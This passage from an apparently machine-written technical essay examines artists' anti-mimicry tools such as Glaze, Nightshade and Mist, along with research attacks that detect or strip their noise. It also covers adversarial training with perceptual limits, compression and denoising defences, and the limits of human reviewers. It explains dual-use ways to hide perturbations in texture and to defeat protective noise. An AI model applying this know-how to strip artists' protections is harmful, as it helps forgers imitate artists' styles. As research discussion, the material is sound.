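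The last column is harder to interpret because, for each picture, Hönig and colleagues took whichever of the four methods people had rated most successful and compared it with a single attempt from unprotected art. If all five attempts were equally good on average and everyone agreed on which was best, the best of the four would win 80% of the time, because any of the five would be equally likely to come first. Results of 54% to 58% therefore do not show that each method matched unprotected art, but they do show what a forger might achieve by making several attempts and keeping the best one.

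Protection also varied widely among artists. With Glaze and the best single method, people preferred the quality of the imitation 12% of the time for one living artist and 56% for two historical ones. The first artist was hard to imitate even from unprotected work, so Glaze may explain little of the low figure. Each artist's percentage is based on 50 votes, which is enough to make a 44-point gap meaningful but not a difference of a few points. Artists cannot check how vulnerable their own style is.

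Even before any processing, Glaze did worse here than in its developers' tests. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original results imply a preference of at most 10% for imitations of protected art. They attribute the difference to small changes in how they fine-tuned the generator. The program that Glaze's developers shared with them used an older generator than the one named in the paper and produced worse imitations of unprotected art. The difference matters because an artist cannot control which generator or settings a forger uses.

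Shan and colleagues relied on the judgments of artists, who may notice failures of style that others miss. Hönig and colleagues used ordinary viewers, and report that most of the artists they approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. They argue that ordinary viewers are potential buyers, so an imitation that satisfies them can harm an artist's business.

### The developers' reply

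In its reply to the study, the Glaze Project accepts that the best method had a significant effect on version 1.1 and some effect on version 2.0. It argues that the method also destroys part of the style the forger wants to learn, because it replaces the artist's pixels with a model's predictions. Smooth art loses little, since the model will probably predict a uniform blue sky correctly, but textured art loses the painter's brushwork, and invented brushstrokes do not help a forger copy that painter.

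Flat-colour art is therefore harder to protect, because it hides less noise from viewers and a model can more easily predict what lies under the noise. The project supports its argument with selected pictures and gives no measured rates for textured and smooth art. Its account is plausible, but a viewing test with both kinds of art would be much better evidence. The project also reports that its first tests understated the attack's strength, because the code from Hönig and colleagues produced better pictures than the project's own version.

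In 2024, the project responded to the study by releasing version 2.1, which included changes to resist this method. Pictures that artists had already posted still had the old protection. An artist can replace the copies on her website, but not any that a forger has already saved. The forger can also wait for better software to defeat the old protection. Both groups regard this as an inherent weakness of such tools.

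Hönig and colleagues and the Glaze project disagree about whether artists should use the tools. Hönig and colleagues warn that false confidence may lead artists to publish work they would otherwise have withheld. The project compares Glaze to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful although attackers sometimes get past them. The risk depends largely on what an artist would do without the tool. Of the artists in Shan and colleagues' survey who post work online, 53% expected to reduce or remove it or had already done so. Misplaced trust in the tool could harm these artists. But an artist who has to post her work to find customers loses little besides some image quality by adding imperfect protection.

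### LightShed and the state of the tools in 2026

Glaze and Nightshade have to be available to artists, so they are also available to anyone who wants to study them. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used this access to train a network on examples of protected pictures. It recognised 99.98% of the pictures with Nightshade's noise and wrongly flagged none of the unprotected ones. The network also estimates and removes the noise, which makes the pictures usable for training again, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say*. Foerster and colleagues also report success against Glaze and say a single network can recognise several kinds of protection.

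Shan and colleagues had tried to detect Glaze with a program trained only on an artist's unprotected pictures. It found fewer than 53% of the protected ones, and over a third of the pictures it flagged were unprotected. The two tests concern different programs, but the contrast fits what is known from steganalysis, where a detector does much better when it can train on examples of the hiding method. Artists' tools are even more vulnerable than a watermark with a secret key, because a forger can make as many examples as he wants.

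According to LightShed's website, artists had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times. The LightShed researchers describe their work as an opportunity to develop better protection with artists, and they release their code only for research. In July 2026, about a year after LightShed's results became public, the Glaze Project's website still did not list it as a known attack. The site listed only IMPRESS and a later attack by Hönig and colleagues.

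Pleimling and colleagues published a wider test in February 2026. They found that general-purpose generative models could remove many kinds of protective noise without being adapted to the particular protection. They did not test Glaze or Nightshade. In one test, they fine-tuned a generator on the 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist, then used another model, CLIP, to compare the generator's pictures with a list of artistic styles.

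| Training pictures | Van Gogh among CLIP's top three styles | Van Gogh ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Protected with Mist | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Processed by an earlier, specialised attack | 48.2% | 0.7% |
| Processed by a general-purpose model | 74.6% | 4.1% |

The processing largely undid Mist's effect on the first measure, but CLIP seldom ranked Van Gogh first. He is also an easy artist to imitate. The Glaze Project warns that its tool does little to protect styles that a generator already knows, and gives Van Gogh as an example. The processed paintings had a PSNR of only 19.6 dB against the originals, a typical difference of about 27 grey levels, so they were further from the originals than the paintings with Mist alone. That difference does not matter to a forger if the style survives.

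LightShed did badly in the first part of this study, in which only 15 participants compared 100 pairs of cat pictures divided among five conditions. The pictures came from generators that had learned from unprotected, protected or processed photographs. Participants preferred pictures based on unprotected photographs to those based on LightShed-processed photographs in more than 85% of comparisons. But they showed no statistically significant preference for pictures based on unprotected photographs over those based on photographs with Mist's noise still in place. Either the noise did little harm here or the test was too small to detect it. The results are therefore weak evidence about how well anyone can remove Mist, though they suggest that LightShed's processing can itself spoil the pictures.

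New protections continue to appear. Pleimling and colleagues counted more than 30 papers on protective noise for images at leading conferences since 2024. Some of these papers present methods for faces or for tracing how someone has used a photograph.

### Training against a perceptual limit

A classifier's developer faces the opposite problem, because the added noise is the attack. In adversarial training, a program repeatedly alters the training pictures to make the classifier fail, and the classifier learns to give the right label anyway. For a classifier f, the aim is to find weights that minimise the average over all training pictures x of

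max loss(f(x′), y), over every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Here y is the correct label, D measures distance, and ε is the limit on that distance. The loss is high when the classifier is wrong, so the classifier trains on the worst change that the program can find within the limit. Developers usually chose the L-infinity norm for D, which sets the same limit on the change at every pixel.

A uniform limit on pixel changes leaves out larger changes that texture would hide. Suppose a developer trains a classifier against changes of up to four grey levels per pixel, and an attacker changes only the textured half of a picture, by ten levels per pixel. If the texture has a standard deviation of 30, the attack raises it only to 31.6, and viewers may well notice nothing. For a linear classifier with weights of equal size, this attack is 25% stronger than the strongest one in training. Raising the limit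 to ten everywhere would cover the attack, but the developer would then also be training against noise that anyone could see in a clear sky.

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi used LPIPS as the distance instead, aiming to cover all changes that mislead a model without people noticing. An attack that shifts colours and one that bends outlines can both have a small LPIPS value, although their norms may be large. They reported that the resulting classifiers also resisted types of attack not used in training, and that the LPIPS limit closely approximated the set of changes people cannot see. This was an important advance on training against one norm at a time, but the claim about what people cannot see needs qualification.

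No distance measure matches human vision perfectly, and its errors have different consequences.

| | Within the limit | Beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot see the change | The classifier trains against it | A gap in the defence |
| People can see the change | The classifier trains against an unnecessary case | Left to human reviewers |

An attacker can search for the gap in the upper right, where D overstates how visible a change is. Training never includes such a change, so the attacker can use it at a strength that people do not notice. Because LPIPS is less reliable on plain backgrounds, the same limit may be above the human threshold for one smooth picture and below it for another. Averaging over the picture can also put a faint change across the whole picture beyond the limit, even if nobody can see it.

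The errors in the lower left waste training on changes that a reviewer could catch, and may reduce accuracy. Suppose a classifier has two independent kinds of evidence for telling cats from dogs. The animals' outlines differ by dozens of grey levels and provide a d-prime of 2. A faint pattern in their fur differs by one level at many pixels and provides a d-prime of 1.5. Together they give a d-prime of √(2² + 1.5²), or 2.5, which makes the classifier right about 89% of the time. An attack that changes pixels by two levels can reverse the fur pattern, so a classifier that has to withstand it must rely on the outlines, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures falls to 84%. A wider limit forces the classifier to give up more evidence of this kind.

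Using human vision to limit which changes a classifier must ignore can reduce its accuracy, even with a perfect measure of what people can see. Texture can hide large changes from people, and a classifier that must ignore all of them may have to ignore differences in texture that would help it identify an object. The loss could be particularly large for aerial pictures, because Burgert and colleagues found that classifiers for these pictures lost much of their accuracy when a filter smoothed the texture.

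### Compression and denoising as defences

A classifier's operator can also process every picture before the classifier receives it, to try to remove the perturbation. JPEG compression does this by rounding coefficients. Suppose the step size is 16 and the attacker stays below the thresholds in the earlier example of Watson's rule. These are 4 for a coefficient of 0, and about 12 or 28 for a coefficient of 64, depending on the exponent.

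| Block | Original coefficient | After the attack | After compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Textured, attacker ignores the rounding | 64 | 71 | 64 |
| Textured, attacker allows for the rounding | 64 | 73 | 80 |

In the flat block, compression removes any change small enough to stay hidden. In the textured block, an attacker who knows the step size needs a change only slightly larger than half a step, which rounding then enlarges from 9 to 16. A test with attacks designed for an uncompressed picture would miss this and make compression look like a better defence than it is. Larger steps would force the attacker to make larger changes but would also remove more of the picture.

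A denoiser works best where the picture is predictable, so it too removes faint changes more easily from smooth areas than from texture. If it smooths texture enough to erase the perturbation, it may also erase detail that the classifier uses. Generative methods such as DiffPure, which began as a defence for classifiers, can replace the lost detail with something plausible. The new detail may still be wrong for the task, for example if the classifier tells crops apart by the surface of the field.

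Hönig and colleagues tested four methods, both simple and generative, with the forger now processing the images instead of the operator. The simplest, which uses no generative model, raised the average preference for imitations of Mist-protected art from 14% to 28%. DiffPure raised it to 37%, and the best method to 44%. These figures concern imitation of style, so they do not show how much accuracy a classifier would recover. But they suggest that redrawing a picture removes more of the effect than covering the noise with other noise.

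Processing helps a forger more than it helps a classifier's operator because the forger acts last. An artist has to choose her noise before the forger chooses his processing, and she cannot change it afterwards. The operator, however, has to choose his processing before the attacker submits a picture, so an attacker who can learn what the processing is, or get a copy of it, can search for a perturbation that survives it. Hönig and colleagues note that attacks designed for a particular defence have repeatedly broken defences that had done well in earlier tests.

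Protection can fail even when its designers know how the images will be processed. Pleimling and colleagues included their own attack in the calculation of protective noise, to try to make the noise survive it. They tested this on UnGANable, which protects photographs of faces from a type of editing software. Of 17 pictures whose protection had failed before, only about one in six withstood the attack afterwards. With SIREN, which lets owners trace whether someone has trained a model on their pictures, detection still fell from 99% to zero.

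Neither result proves that resistant noise is impossible. For UnGANable, the search for better noise stopped improving after four steps, which suggests that the search itself failed, and a different method might find noise that this one missed. The test is still useful to artists because it shows that a developer cannot add a known attack to an existing tool and assume that the next version will withstand it.

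### Inspection by people

Human reviewers are supposed to catch changes that are too large for the other defences. Without the original, a reviewer has to judge an image by what pictures usually look like. Fine ripples are suspicious in a clear sky, which normally has none, but in foliage they could be part of the leaves. A reviewer can therefore be expected to notice moderately strong noise in smooth areas, but not changes an attacker has placed in texture.

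Even noise that a reviewer sees may not be a sign of malice. It could come from a camera or compression, or an artist may have added it with Glaze to protect their work. Rejecting every picture with a visible pattern would exclude some of these artists.

Inspection is harder still when attacks are rare. In the test of *Latent Transfer Attack*, eight viewers who were not shown the originals flagged 8.5% of unaltered pictures as modified, and 43% of those altered by the least visible attack. If reviewers with the same rates inspected 1,000 pictures, one of them altered by this attack, they would flag about 85 unaltered pictures and have a 43% chance of flagging the altered one. On average, only one in 200 flagged pictures would actually be altered. With the most visible attack in that test, this would rise only to one in 100, because the number of false alarms would stay the same.

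Reviewers can demand stronger evidence before they flag a picture, but they will then miss more attacks. Experience may help. Some of the artists in Shan and colleagues' survey said they could tell imitations from an artist's real work on close inspection, but doubted that the public would. However, skill at judging style may not extend to detecting faint noise.

Time also limits what a reviewer can see. A Full HD picture at 60 pixels per degree covers about 576 square degrees. The patches in Sebastian and colleagues' experiment were 0.8 degrees wide and stayed on the screen for a quarter of a second. Inspecting the whole picture one such patch at a time would take 900 glances and almost four minutes. People can notice strong noise outside the patch they are looking at, so this overestimates the time needed to find an obvious attack. But a reviewer who has five seconds per picture can examine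 only a small part of it closely.

Magnification makes fine noise easier to see because it lowers the noise's spatial frequency at the eye. The formula for block-frequency maps gives the following thresholds for stripes one pixel wide on a plain background.

| Enlargement | Cycles per degree | Threshold relative to normal size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100% |
| 2 times | 15 | 10% |
| 4 times | 7.5 | 4% |
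| 8 times | 3.75 | 2% |

Most of the benefit of magnification comes from the first doubling. The software has to enlarge the pixels without smoothing between them, or it may blur away the noise that the reviewer is looking for. Magnification also takes time. At four times the normal size, the picture covers 16 times the area, and the same patch-by-patch inspection would take an hour. Magnification is likely to help less in textured areas, because the texture still masks the noise.

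Access to the original image helps much more, provided that a computer makes the comparison. Watson and colleagues' results suggest that people do not subtract one display from another, so the texture still masks the change when a reviewer views the two pictures side by side. A program can subtract the original and multiply the result by 50, turning a change of one grey level into a difference of 50 levels, which is easily visible on a uniform background.

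Subtracting the original from a suspect image isolates an attack only if the two match in every other respect. Resizing or compressing either one also produces differences, usually strongest around edges and in texture, so a reviewer may have difficulty telling ordinary processing from an attack. Someone who has a trustworthy original can often skip the comparison and give the original to the classifier.
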